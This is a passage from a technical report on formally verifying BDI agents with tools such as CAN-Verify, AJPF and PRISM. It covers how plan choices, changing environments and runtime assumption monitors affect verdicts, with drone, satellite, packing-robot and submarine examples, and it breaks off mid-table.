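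Benjumea and colleagues used other methods to check the parts that AJPF did not cover. They used Dafny, a language with a built-in program verifier, to prove that a model of the component that relays driving commands sends zero velocity whenever a stop request is active. In the laboratory, they moved obstacles into the robot's way while it was driving, and it stopped every time it detected one within the safety distance.

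## How a model represents plan choices made at run time

A BDI agent with several tasks chooses, as it runs, which pending event to take up, which applicable plan to use for that event, and which of its intentions to advance next. If a plan has concurrent parts, the agent also chooses which part to advance. The rules of CAN permit every available option for each choice, but a running agent has to take one.

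A model can represent these choices in four ways, which give the verdict different meanings.

| Treatment | What the checker explores | What the verdict is about |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the choices open | Every option | Every possible way of choosing |
| Fix them by the interpreter's rule | The option the interpreter would take | Agents that follow the same rule |
| Draw them from a probability distribution | Every option, with its probability | Agents that choose with those probabilities |
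| Compute the best strategy | Every option | The best and worst results that any way of choosing can achieve |

### Leaving the choices open

CAN-Verify leaves the choices open. It represents the agent as a bigraph, a diagram of labelled items that can sit inside one another and share links. Rewriting rules, each of which replaces one pattern of items with another, turn the bigraph for one configuration into the bigraph for the next. Xu and colleagues describe five steps:

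1. The tool translates the CAN program into a bigraph. Along the way it runs the static check, which looks for errors such as undefined actions and events without plans.
2. It turns the part of each requirement that concerns a single state, such as "the agent believes `at_work`", into a pattern. Every state that matches the pattern gets a label.
3. A program called BigraphER takes the bigraph for the starting state and applies the rewriting rules in every possible way, which produces the transition system.
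4. The tool turns the temporal part of each requirement into a formula of computation tree logic.
5. PRISM checks the formulas on the transition system.

The open choices enter in the third step, because the rewriting rule for selecting a plan can apply to any applicable plan.

By default, the tool checks whether the task succeeds on all paths, succeeds on some path, fails on all paths and fails on some path. A programmer can add requirements in a restricted form of English. For example, the tool translates "In all possible executions, eventually the belief at_work holds" into A [F `at_work`]. The programmer can replace at_work with another belief, but the tool accepts no other change to the wording.

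The verdict is useful only if the rewriting rules reproduce CAN correctly. Archibald and colleagues proved that for every step CAN permits, some finite sequence of rewriting steps has the same result. The model therefore includes every CAN run, which a guarantee over all paths requires. The theorem does not cover the converse, that CAN permits every run of the model. A counterexample could in principle come from the encoding, so a programmer may want to check it against the CAN rules.

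### A fault that depends on the order of steps

The dust-and-photo drone shows why it can matter that the model leaves choices open. Its plan runs two jobs concurrently, each with three actions.

| Job | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | Collect the dust | Analyse it | Send back the data |
| Photography | Focus the camera | Save the shots | Compress them |

The static check finds no problem because every event has a plan and every action has a definition. It does not examine the order of the drone's actions. The two jobs can interleave, so the six actions can occur in 20 different orders if preconditions are ignored.

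Model checking covers all of these orders, which is how Archibald and colleagues found the clash over storage. Xu and colleagues fixed it by changing one symbol in the program, so that the drone finishes the dust job before it starts the photography. This leaves only one order for the six actions, but the drone can no longer focus its camera during the dust job.

The original program would also avoid the failure on an interpreter that always finished the first job before starting the second. A developer who checked the program only on that interpreter would miss the fault, which could appear later on an interpreter that alternates between jobs.

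### Fixing the choices as the interpreter does

In AJPF, the interpreter's rules determine the agent's choices. A Gwendolen agent takes the first applicable plan in its list and, by default, handles its intentions in first-in-first-out order. Xu and colleagues see this way of selecting plans as a discrepancy, because the published rules of BDI languages usually allow any applicable plan.

A fixed rule also makes the verdict depend on the order of the plans in the file. If the commuter's plan to drive to work comes before its plan to cycle, the agent never cycles, and the requirement that it never becomes tired is true. Swapping the plans makes the requirement false, even though neither plan has changed. A developer who relies on a fixed-choice verdict therefore has to repeat the check after reordering the plans, whereas the order doesn't affect the verdict if the model leaves the choice open.

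Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2023) note in *Quantitative modelling and analysis of BDI agents* that most BDI platforms let developers control which plan the agent adopts, and that customised selection is often where an implementation departs from the published rules.

### Applying a verdict to an agent that chooses differently

Suppose a developer checks a program using a model that allows any applicable plan to be chosen, then deploys it on an interpreter that takes the first applicable plan. Every run of the deployed agent is also a run of the model, so any property that holds on all runs of the model also holds on all runs of the agent.

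For example, the drone that retrieves an object completes its task on every path, so it will do so whether the interpreter always takes the first flight route or picks one at random.

The reverse inference fails. If driving is first in the commuter's list, a check that follows the list shows that the agent never becomes tired. That verdict does not apply to an agent that may take any applicable plan, because it can choose to cycle instead of driving. The table shows which verdicts carry over in each direction.

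| Verdict | From any plan to first plan | From first plan to any plan |
|---|---|---|
| True on all paths | Carries over | May not hold |
| Not true on all paths | May not hold | Carries over |
| True on some path | May not hold | Carries over |
| Not true on any path | Carries over | May not hold |

As the second row shows, a failure found with open choices may never occur in the deployed agent, because the counterexample is a run that CAN permits but the interpreter might never produce. The developer then has to decide whether to correct the program or rely on the interpreter's rule.

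Formulas that combine "on all paths" with "on some path" need care. For example, "On all paths, it is always the case that the agent can still get home on some path" is a guarantee over all paths, but it also claims that a path home exists, and a fixed selection rule may remove that path.

The inference also assumes that the model and the agent differ only in how they choose, but CAN and Gwendolen also differ in how they handle failed plans. CAN automatically tries the backups, whereas Archibald and colleagues explain that a Gwendolen programmer has to write explicit rules for replacing a failed plan. The conference traveller would need such a rule in Gwendolen to give up on driving and fly instead. A guarantee from CAN-Verify therefore does not automatically apply to a Gwendolen version of the same agent.

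### Drawing the choices from a probability distribution

When a task can fail on some path, a developer may want to know how likely the failure is. If the model assigns a probability to each option, the transition system becomes a Markov chain, in which each state has fixed probabilities for the next state. PRISM can then calculate the probability that the task succeeds.

These probabilities have to reflect how the agent chooses. Archibald and colleagues gave all transitions equal probability when they exported their drone models to PRISM. The formulas they checked concern all paths or some path, so the results don't depend on these probabilities. But a success probability calculated from the same files would depend on the arbitrary assumption that transitions are equally likely.

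In *Probabilistic BDI Agents* (2021), Archibald, Calder and colleagues compared several selection rules for a robot that wraps two products on a production line and moves them to storage. Each product spoils after a certain number of the agent's steps. A premium bag always works. A standard bag is cheaper, but the robot can choose it only if at least three steps remain, and the product then has a 10 percent chance of being lost on the way to storage.

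The 2023 study by Archibald and colleagues extended the comparison, allowing 10 steps for the first product and 14 for the second, up from 8 and 12 in the earlier version. The table shows the probability of each result when the robot takes up both events first and always uses its preferred bag.

| Rule for choosing between the products | Both succeed | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
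|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most urgent first | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| First come, first served (the second product arrived earlier) | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Alternate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Random, weighted by urgency | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| The same, but setting aside products already packed or spoiled | 0.51 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| The same, also allowing for the steps needed to pack a product | 0.97 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |

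The fourth rule gives each product a weight of 1/(*d* + *p*)³, where *d* is the number of steps left before it spoils and *p* is the number of steps the robot has already spent on it. At the start, the weights are 1/1000 and 1/2744, so the robot picks the first product with a probability of about 0.73.

The first three rules never save both products. The most-urgent-first rule makes the robot finish the first product while the second one spoils. With the fourth rule, the robot sometimes spends steps on a product that is already safely packed, and the fifth rule corrects this. The designers found the last two rules by looking at which product was failing and adjusting the weights, without changing the plans.

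The choice of bag mattered much less. When the robot chose at random between applicable bags, but favored the standard one while there was plenty of time, the best result rose only from 0.97 to 0.98. Under the most-urgent-first rule, the risk of losing the first product fell from 0.10 to about 0.07, because the robot now used the standard bag about two times out of three.

The timing of event selection had a larger effect. In one version, the robot chose at random between taking up an event, advancing an intention and removing a finished one, with weights that depended on its progress. Previously, it had taken up both events first. The highest probability of saving both products fell from 0.97 to 0.90. With the alternating rule, both products failed in 80 percent of runs, whereas the second had always succeeded before.

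Archibald and colleagues also raised the failure rate of the standard bag from 10 to 90 percent. Under the most-urgent-first rule, the probability that the first product succeeded fell from over 0.9 to below 0.4. Under the best rule, the probability of saving both products fell by no more than 0.2. The best rule makes the robot switch between products more often, so the robot is less likely to have enough time left to use a standard bag.

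All these results depend on the starting state. In the 2021 version, which allowed two fewer steps for each product, the alternating rule lost both products every time. The later version also modelled how events are selected in more detail, so the extra time may not be the only reason for the difference.

Random choices also make the model larger. In the 2021 study, Archibald and colleagues generated a transition system with 31 states in about a minute when the robot always took the preferred plan and the most urgent product. When the robot chose both at random, the system had 697 states and took nearly five hours to generate.

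A probability of 0.97 applies only to a robot that uses the same weights. According to the same model, a robot running on a platform that alternates between intentions would have no chance of saving both products.

### Computing the best strategy

The designers of the packing robot had to invent each selection rule before they could test it. A probabilistic model checker can instead search for the best rule. The search requires a Markov decision process (MDP), a transition system with both open choices and random outcomes. *Quantitative Verification and Strategy Synthesis for BDI Agents*, by Archibald, Calder and colleagues, defines an MDP as a tuple (*S*, *s̄*, *α*, *δ*). *S* is the set of states, *s̄* is the starting state and *α* is a set of actions. For each action *a* available in a state *s*, *δ*(*s*, *a*) gives the probabilities of the possible next states.

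An action in an MDP can be a decision, such as selecting the second plan. In CAN, a single rule covers the selection of any applicable plan. Archibald and colleagues replaced it with a numbered rule for each plan, and did the same for events and intentions, so each decision became a separate action in the MDP. The random outcomes come from the agent's physical actions, which may fail.

A strategy specifies which action to take in each state. Once the strategy is fixed, only the random outcomes are left, so the task has a definite probability of success. The query Pmax=? [F *p*] returns the highest probability that *p* eventually holds under any strategy, and Pmin=? [F *p*] returns the lowest. To answer the first query, the checker finds a strategy that achieves the maximum, a process called strategy synthesis, and it can give that strategy to the developer.

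For this analysis, the researchers used a version of the packing robot with less reliable equipment. Wrapping and moving a product can now each fail, with a probability of 30 percent for a standard bag and 10 percent for a premium one.

| Query | Probability that both products succeed |
|---|---|
| Lowest under any strategy | 0 |
| Highest under any strategy | 0.6561 |
| Highest with two standard bags | 0 |
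| Highest with at least one standard bag | 0.3969 |

The maximum, 0.6561, is 0.9⁴, the probability that two wrapping actions and two moves all succeed with premium bags. With one bag of each kind, the probability is 0.7² × 0.9² = 0.3969. With two standard bags, it would be 0.7⁴, or about 0.24, if there were enough time, but it is zero because the robot cannot wrap both products early enough to use them. The maximum is lower than the earlier 0.97 because this version has higher failure rates, so the two figures cannot be used to compare the selection rules.

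The best strategy is to wrap the more urgent product, then the other one, and only then move both to storage. The fifth and sixth rules in the earlier table already encourage this order, since they steer the robot away from a wrapped product while the other still needs wrapping.

The minimum and maximum bound the result for every way of choosing plans, whether by a fixed rule or at random. An agent is therefore guaranteed at least the minimum, but a robot may do much worse than the maximum of 0.6561 if its interpreter follows a different rule from the one that achieves it.

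In a second example, a rover has to carry out experiments at two sites and return to base, and its movements always succeed. The highest probability of completing both experiments is 1 and the lowest is 0. In a bad run, the rover travels to the first site but switches to its other task before doing the experiment, so it leaves for the second site. It may then switch back before doing the second experiment and return to the first site. CAN discards plans that fail, so the rover can eventually run out of plans for moving and get stuck.

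The checker's first strategy for the rover completed both experiments but included unnecessary trips, because the query was only for the highest probability of success, which extra travel did not reduce. When Archibald and colleagues assigned costs and asked for the lowest-cost way to succeed, the checker produced the expected strategy, which was to visit each site in turn, do the experiment there, and return. They suggest that developers can use results like this to tell whether a simple fixed order is enough or whether the agent needs a more advanced method of choosing.

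The same query would not work for the packing robot, which always has some chance of losing a product. Both checkers used in the study, PRISM and Storm, treat the expected cost of reaching a goal as infinite if there is any chance of never reaching it. The researchers instead calculated the trade-off between saving both products and using a standard bag. Some points on the trade-off curve require a strategy that begins with a random choice, and the researchers say it is still unclear how to interpret such strategies.

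Archibald, Sevegnani and Xu (2025), in *Modelling and verifying BDI agents under uncertainty*, added strategy synthesis to an extended version of CAN-Verify, which they tried on a robotic submarine. The method selects only among plans already in the library. The agent benefits only if the developer builds the resulting strategy into its selection rule. The strategy covers only the states in the model, so it provides no plan choice if an outside change puts the agent in a configuration that the model does not contain.

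## Changes in the world during the run

In the CAN models described so far, only the agent's own actions change its beliefs, so the starting state also fixes the agent's surroundings. A bus strike that begins during the commute can then put the agent in a situation the model doesn't cover. To handle such changes, some researchers add to the model a description of how the world may change. Others let the agent receive any perception. Still others state their assumptions about the world and monitor for violations while the agent runs.

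### A world that moves once per cycle

Archibald and colleagues model a dynamic environment as a finite automaton alongside the agent. Each state of the automaton consists of the facts that hold in it and any new tasks for the agent. The automaton has one starting state and a function δ that lists, for each state, the states that may come next. For example, a state with fair weather might have four possible next states, because the weather may stay fair or turn harsh, and a delivery request may or may not come in. The model assigns no probabilities to these next states, and the checker explores all of them.

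The world and the agent then take turns:

1. The world moves to one of the states on the list.
2. The agent perceives the result. It replaces its entire belief base with a copy of the world's state, and the model deletes new tasks from the world so that the agent does not adopt them twice.
3. The agent takes one step. It either adds a newly perceived task to its pending events or follows one of the usual CAN rules.

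Actions also work differently than in ordinary CAN, where driving to work adds `at_work` directly to the belief base. Here it changes the state of the world, and the agent learns of the change the next time it perceives. Someone else can undo the action before the agent notices that it worked.

One move represents everything that happens outside the agent during a cycle, however long the cycle takes. Archibald and colleagues chose this because a cycle's duration depends on the hardware and is hard to predict at design time. It also keeps the number of states down, but the model leaves out a squall that starts and ends within one cycle. Timing matters in simulations too, where the way outside events interleave with the agents' reasoning essentially determines how the agents run, according to *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026).

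### A drone that must not fly home in a storm

Archibald and colleagues tried the method on a drone that patrols an area until it detects something of interest, such as a missing person, and then returns to base. In harsh weather it should park and wait. With shortened names, its two main plans are:

```
mission : true <- goal(detection, search, false); return
search  : true <- goal(harsh_weather, patrol, false); pause
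```

Each `goal` contains a success condition, a program to repeat and a failure condition. The drone repeats `search` until it believes it has detected something. Within `search`, it patrols until the weather turns harsh and then pauses. To pause, it parks if it is not already parked, then waits.

The world starts with fair weather, nothing to detect and a request for the mission. At each move, an object may appear, the weather may turn harsh, or both may happen. Once an object appears, it stays in view, and harsh weather lasts until the drone has waited.

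The safety requirement is ¬E [F (`harsh_weather` ∧ ¬`returned` ∧ X X `returned`)]. It rules out any path on which the drone believes the weather is harsh and that it has not returned, and two states later believes it has returned. The formula needs two "next" operators because the drone first carries out the action and then perceives its effect.

The checker found the requirement false, and the counterexamples revealed two flaws:

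- The weather turns harsh and the drone begins to park. Before it has finished waiting, an object comes into view. This satisfies the success condition of the outer goal, so the drone abandons the pause and flies home through the storm.
- The weather turns harsh just after the drone has detected something. The next step is `return`, and nothing in the plan makes that step depend on the weather.

If the drone's beliefs could change only through its own actions, a check from the same starting state would find neither flaw, because the weather would stay fair and no object would appear.

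To repair the program, Archibald and colleagues added fair weather to the success condition of the search and gave the return flight the same structure as the patrol:

```
mission : true <- goal(detection & not harsh_weather, search, false);
                  goal(returned & not harsh_weather, go_home, false)
go_home : true <- goal(harsh_weather, return, false); pause
```

The table shows the results for both designs.

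| | First design | Repaired design |
|---|---|---|
| The drone never returns in harsh weather | False | True |
| The mission always ends eventually | False | False |
| A mission request always reaches the pending events | True | True |
| The drone always takes up a pending mission | True | True |
| States | 167 | 282 |
| Transitions | 242 | 373 |
| Time to build the transition system | 54.05 s | 128.89 s |

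The mission can go on forever in either design, because there may never be anything to detect, or the weather may turn harsh every time the drone is about to patrol or fly home. This is not a programming error, since no drone that obeys the weather rule could finish the mission under those conditions. To prove that the mission ends, the developer would have to assume something about the world, for instance that an object eventually appears and the weather then stays fair for long enough.

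### Testing the claim of "all possible environments"

The check by Archibald and colleagues covers all of the agent's behaviours only in the environments that their automaton can produce, although they describe it as covering all possible environments.

The automaton also has a fixed starting state. This hardly matters for the weather, because the world changes before the drone first perceives it, so the drone may find a storm at once. But the model includes only one mission request, at the start, so the verdict does not cover a drone that receives a second mission while still carrying out the first.

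The programmer also writes the transitions by hand. In this model, a detected object never disappears from view, although in a real search a missing person might walk away. Harsh weather always clears once the drone has waited. The flight home is a single action that takes effect at once, so a storm cannot begin during the flight.

The commuter example shows how much can depend on the transitions. Suppose the commuter has no car, there is no strike at first, and the programmer lets a strike begin at any time and then continue indefinitely. If the strike begins after the commuter has selected the bus, the commuter switches to walking, and A [F `at_work`] is true. Suppose the union can also call off the strike. The commuter selects the bus, drops that plan for walking when the strike begins, and then the strike ends before the commuter sets off. The walking plan requires the belief `bus_strike`,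 and the only backup left is driving, which requires a car. The commuter therefore stays at home, and A [F `at_work`] is false, although the program and the starting state are the same.

The modelled drone copies the whole state of the world into its belief base in every cycle, so it never acts on a wrong or missing reading. Archibald and colleagues note that their framework does not support partial observability. A real drone with a faulty weather sensor could fly home in a storm even with the repaired program.

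### Letting any perception arrive

Another approach is to work out which perceptions an agent can receive and have the model checker try every combination of them, instead of writing rules for the world. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) do this in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, using AJPF with a Java environment that picks the perceptions at random. The environment has no rules about what the agent's actions achieve, so the expected perception may or may not arrive after any action.

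In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Dennis gives the example of a robot that has one plan for stopping when it believes there is an obstacle and another for following a path when it believes there is a path. The robot must try to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. The two possible beliefs give four combinations. If the programmer has given the path plan priority, the robot fails when it perceives both an obstacle and a path, because it follows the path. Dennis describes this as typical of the errors the method finds.

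This kind of check establishes only that the agent decides correctly given what it believes. Dennis and colleagues prove that the agent never believes something bad is happening, rather than that nothing bad ever happens. Fisher, Dennis and Webster, in a paper also called *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, defend this on two grounds. First, no model of the real world is exact, so a check cannot establish for certain what an action will do. Second, they compare the agent to a person, whose behaviour counts as safe if they competently made the safest decision they could with the information they had. For them, the crucial requirement is that the agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. An accident caused by a wrong belief is a different failure and calls for separate work on the sensors.

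A result about beliefs can still support a conclusion about the world if someone adds the missing assumptions. Dennis and colleagues show this with a robot that searches a three-by-three grid for a survivor. They used AJPF to prove that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it eventually believes it has visited all nine squares. It follows that the robot finds the survivor, provided that it believes it sees a human exactly when one is in its square, that it is always right about its own position, and that the survivor stays in one place. If the survivor can move, the proof fails because the two might never be in the same square at the same time.

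### Satellites in formation

The main case study in Dennis and colleagues' paper is a group of satellites in low Earth orbit. Each satellite must move to an assigned position in a formation and hold it. It has three thrusters, *x*, *y* and *z*, each with two fuel lines, so it can switch lines if one breaks. A BDI agent makes the decisions, and conventional control software calculates routes and fires the thrusters. A separate component turns sensor data into beliefs such as "thruster *x* is broken". Dennis and colleagues read that component's code to find out which beliefs the agent could receive.

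Most of the properties need assumptions, because a random environment may never provide what the agent is waiting for. For example, the satellite asks the control software for a route, and one assumption is that planning succeeds. It is written □(A(sat, request_plan) → ◇B(sat, have_plan)), which means that whenever the satellite requests a plan, it eventually believes it has one. This assumption is part of the formula AJPF checks, so a reader can see what the result depends on. The table shows six of the verified properties.

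| Property | Thrusters that can break | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If planning and flying the route always succeed, the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position. | None | 33 | 10 s |
| If planning succeeds, the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken. | *x*, *y*, *z* | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| If planning and flying succeed and thruster *x* can always be repaired, the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position. | *x* | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
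| The satellite tells the leader that it is holding its position only if it believes so. | None | 472 | 3 min 15 s |
| If all four satellites respond, the leader eventually believes they have formed a line. | None | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| If all four respond, then whenever the leader believes they are in a square, it eventually believes they are in a line. | None | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

The team had already tested the software in simulation, where a "gremlin" agent caused hardware failures, and on physical models that people pushed off course. Model checking still found missing plans. The agent had no suitable response if it aborted a manoeuvre and then learned that a thruster had just broken, or if a thruster it had repaired was reported broken again. The programmers added plans for these cases. Fisher and colleagues describe another bug, found when a proof failed. A satellite ordered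 to go somewhere else while it was returning to its path could try to move to two places at once.

### What still depends on the start

The objection to fixed starting states is much weaker here, because the agent's initial beliefs about the world no longer determine what it will believe later. If the commuter received its beliefs about the car and the strike as random perceptions, a single check would cover all 16 combinations of the four belief atoms, including those missing from the three starting states listed in the program.

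The check still begins with particular goals, internal beliefs and plans. In the single-satellite checks, the satellite always began with the goal of taking the middle position in a line. The check doesn't randomise intentions either, so it covers a half-finished manoeuvre only if the program can reach it from that starting state.

Dennis and colleagues also made two simplifications to keep the search manageable. First, perceptions change only when the agent acts, as if reasoning took no time. A commuter checked this way could not learn of a strike between selecting the bus and boarding it, which is when the earlier failures occurred. Second, they limited which perceptions could arrive. In the third row of the satellite table, only thruster *x* can break, because including the other two made the automaton for the property too large to build in a reasonable time. The result therefore does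 not show that a satellite with two broken thrusters reaches its position.

### False alarms and wrong beliefs

If a property holds for every sequence of perceptions, it also holds for the sequences that occur in reality, provided the environment includes them. A failure is less informative, because the counterexample may depend on perceptions that never occur. Seven of the commuter's 16 combinations are contradictory, such as those in which it believes a car is both available and unavailable. Dennis and colleagues had a similar case with a cruise control agent, which could receive reports that the driver was braking and accelerating at the same time. They point out that a broken sensor might send such reports, so it isn't always clear which cases a developer can ignore.

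Even a positive result doesn't prove anything about the world. Fisher and colleagues discuss a satellite that has to stay on a particular path. They cannot prove that it never leaves the path, since that would require an impossibly strong assumption about its surroundings. They can verify that once it believes it is off the path, it will form the intention to return. Noticing the deviation depends on its sensors and getting back depends on its thrusters, so engineers have to analyse both separately.

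### Assumptions that a monitor can check

A developer can reduce false alarms and the size of the search by assuming that certain situations will not occur. If one of them occurs anyway, the verdict may no longer apply. To detect this, *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that uses each assumption to generate both an environment for AJPF and a monitor, which observes the running system and reports when the assumption is violated. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a similar role for monitors in machines with learned components.

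The notation has three main forms:

| Form | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| When | When the car believes `driver_accelerates`, it believes `safe`. | The driver accelerates only while it is safe to do so. |
| Before | The car believes `driver_accelerates` before believing `at_speed_limit`. | The car reaches the speed limit only after the driver has accelerated at some point. |
| Cause | The action `control_mast(open)` causes the rover to believe `mast(open)`. | The command to open the mast always works. |

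The first two examples come from a cruise control agent. It can perceive whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is accelerating and whether the driver is braking. Without assumptions, AJPF has to check all 16 combinations. The first assumption removes the four in which the driver accelerates when it is unsafe.

Ferrando and colleagues checked the property □(B(car, safe) → □◇(B(car, safe) ∨ B(car, braking))). This means that once the car believes accelerating is safe, it must keep returning to a state in which it believes either that accelerating is safe or that it is braking. The original agent could overrule the driver by braking in unsafe conditions, but they then changed the program to leave the driver in charge.

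| Program | Without assumptions | With both assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True (7,378 states, 12 min 7 s) | True (2,947 states, 4 min 33 s) |
| Driver in charge | False | True |

When the driver is in charge, the property fails without assumptions because a driver who keeps accelerating in unsafe conditions prevents the car from ever braking. It holds under the assumption that nobody does this. In a motorway simulation, the researchers violated this assumption and were able to make the car crash. The monitor reported the violation at the moment of the unsafe acceleration. It took about half a millisecond per event on average and used almost no extra memory. It did not prevent the crash because it only checks events against the assumptions.

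The second assumption is questionable. Ferrando and colleagues justify it by saying that a car must have accelerated to reach the speed limit, but the formula refers to the driver, and the agent can accelerate by itself. Cruise control is normally meant to reach the speed limit without the driver's help. The check with assumptions leaves out these runs, and the monitor would report a violation during an ordinary drive. Dennis describes another version of the experiment, which uses the more plausible assumption that the driver never presses both pedals at once. This assumption and the one about safe acceleration together reduced the check from 4,906 states and 32 minutes 17 seconds to 1,677 states and 8 minutes 22 seconds.

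Some agents cannot be checked without assumptions. Ferrando and colleagues also studied a simulated Mars rover with eight possible perceptions, and AJPF ran out of memory when it tried to check the rover without any assumptions. With nine assumptions, including the mast assumption listed in the table, it verified a property of the patrol in 51 seconds, using 10,438 states.

### What the monitor can miss

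To test the rover's monitor, the researchers made the mast fail to open. The monitor reported the failure only when the rover issued its next command, to turn its wheels. The assumption requires the belief `mast(open)` to be the next relevant event after the command to open the mast, but it sets no deadline. If the rover had waited, the monitor would have reported nothing until the program ended.

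The monitor tracks the agent's actions and the beliefs that the sensor software adds or removes. If a sensor fails to detect a car ahead and the belief `safe` remains, the driver can accelerate without violating any assumption. The monitor also has a starting state, because the compiler needs the initial status of the beliefs `safe` and `driver_accelerates` to translate the assumption about safe acceleration. In the example, neither belief is present initially.

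A violation means the system has left the conditions under which the property was checked, but the property may still hold. Ferrando and colleagues do not try to separate dangerous violations from harmless ones. Dennis suggests logging the violation, handing control to a human or switching to a fail-safe mode. The researchers have also not proved that the environment AJPF uses behaves exactly as the stated assumptions require, so an error in the translation could affect the verdict without triggering the monitor.

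A monitor cannot refute a liveness assumption during operation. The satellite checks, for example, assume that a requested plan eventually arrives, and a monitor can detect only that it has not arrived yet. To get an alarm, a developer has to replace "eventually" with a time limit, which is a stronger assumption and may fail when the original would have held.

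## Success probabilities at the start and in mid-mission

A probability of success, like any other verdict, applies to the starting state, and the agent's chances may be very different once it has chosen some plans and carried out some actions. Farrell and colleagues build their case against fixed starting states on this point. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Most current methods analyse BDI agents before deployment, from fixed starting states.
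2. BDI agents make decisions during operation.
3. People often need to know how those decisions affect the chance of success.
4. Updating the starting state by hand and repeating the check is inefficient and error-prone.
5. BDI agents therefore need a more efficient and error-resistant method of analysis that works at run time.

Farrell and colleagues give no worked example, but the robotic submarine that Archibald and colleagues used to try out CAN-Verify can serve as one, because its program is short enough that the probabilities can be recomputed by hand.

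### The submarine and its evidence weights

The submarine has to find a pipeline on the seabed, survey it and report to human operators. Its mission plan posts three events in that order, and for each event the library has three plans, which differ only in depth. At "low" depth, far from the seabed, the submarine sees a wider area but recognises the pipe less reliably. At "high" depth it sees the pipe better, but seaweed is more likely to wrap around the thruster.

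In ordinary CAN, a fact is either in the belief base or not. In this version, each possible belief has two whole numbers, one for the evidence in favour and one for the evidence against. The agent holds the belief if the first number is larger and holds its negation if the second is larger. If they are equal, it holds neither. New information adds to one of the numbers, so the order in which it arrives makes no difference.

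The submarine starts with these weights:

- `thruster_functional`: (3, 1), so it believes the thruster works;
- `pipe_found`: (0, 3), so it believes it has not found the pipe;
- `report_sent`: (0, 2), so it believes it has not sent the report.

Archibald and colleagues chose weights over probabilities partly because it is often hard to put an exact probability on a belief, and partly because the usual probabilistic alternative takes too much computation for large problems. The program has a separate probability for each outcome of an action. For example, a high scan has a 0.9 chance of adding 5 to the evidence for `pipe_found` and a 0.1 chance of adding 1 to the evidence against it.

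| Action and belief affected | Low depth | Medium depth | High depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan (`pipe_found`) | 0.4: 3 for; 0.6: 1 against | 0.6: 4 for; 0.4: no change | 0.9: 5 for; 0.1: 1 against |
| Survey (`thruster_functional`) | 0.9: 3 for; 0.1: 7 against | 0.8: 1 for; 0.2: 5 against | 0.6: 2 for; 0.4: 6 against |
| Report (`report_sent`) | 0.9: 3 for; 0.1: 2 against | 0.8: 3 for; 0.2: 2 against | 0.7: 3 for; 0.3: 2 against |

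The submarine can begin the mission and select a scan only if it believes the thruster works. It can select a survey only if it believes it has found the pipe, and it can select a report only if it believes both.

### Recomputing the published results

Archibald and colleagues report three figures for this program.

| Query | Probability |
|---|---|
| Lowest probability of mission success under any strategy | 0 |
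| Highest probability of mission success under any strategy | 0.81 |
| Highest probability of eventually holding all three beliefs together | 0.73 |

The best strategy is to scan at high depth and then survey and report at low depth. A successful scan at high depth changes the weights for `pipe_found` from (0, 3) to (5, 3), so the submarine can survey. A successful survey at low depth changes `thruster_functional` to (6, 1), so it can report. The probability that the scan and survey both succeed is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

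The mission counts as a success once the submarine has carried out the reporting action, even if the message never arrives. Archibald and colleagues give this as the reason the third figure is lower than the second. Holding all three beliefs also requires a successful transmission, so the probability is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 0.73.

For the minimum of 0, they suggest that the submarine may have scanned too low and missed the pipe. With the printed weights, however, the submarine cannot succeed after a low scan even if it detects the pipe. Detection adds 3 to the evidence in favour, which only equals the 3 already against. At (3, 3) the submarine does not believe it has found the pipe, so no survey plan is applicable.

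The submarine cannot try another scan either. In CAN, the scanning plan is complete once the agent has carried out its action, whatever the scan detected, and the agent then discards the plans for the other two depths. Since the mission plan has no backup, the agent gives up the mission.

### The same mission, part of the way through

The table below shows how the range of possible success probabilities changes during the mission. The figures in every row except the first were derived for this report from the printed program.

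| Point in the mission | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.81 |
| Low scan selected | 0 | 0 |
| Medium scan selected | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| High scan selected | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Medium or high scan has succeeded | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Any scan has failed | 0 | 0 |
| Low survey selected | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Medium survey selected | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| High survey selected | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Survey has succeeded | 1 | 1 |
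| Survey has failed | 0 | 0 |

After the submarine selects the medium scan, its best chance of success is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, since the scan succeeds with probability 0.6 and the best survey with probability 0.9. Its worst chance is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, if it surveys at high depth.

The starting success probability of 0.81 is an average over what may happen next. With the best strategy, 90 percent of submarines complete the scan and then have a 0.9 chance of success, while the other 10 percent have no chance. The 0.81 figure is correct at the start, but no submarine has that chance once it has finished its scan.

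In general, the highest success probability at a state *s*, written *V*(*s*), satisfies

*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of Σ *δ*(*s*, *a*)(*s′*) × *V*(*s′*)

where *a* ranges over the available actions and the sum is over the possible next states *s′*. *V* is 1 once the task has succeeded and 0 where success has become impossible. Since the submarine's mission has no loops, one can start from the end and work backward to the start.

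Farrell and colleagues use a Markov chain, so each state has a single success probability instead of a range. If the submarine picked each depth with equal probability, its chance of success would be about 0.38 at the start. This would rise to 0.69 after the submarine selected the high scan, or 0.46 after the medium scan, and fall to 0 after the low scan.

### Changing the starting evidence

The tie after a low scan depends on the initial weights for `pipe_found`. The next table, also derived from the program, varies the initial evidence against the belief and keeps the evidence for it at 0. The middle columns give the best chance of success once the submarine has selected each scan.

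| Initial evidence against | Low scan | Medium scan | High scan | Lowest under any strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.24 |
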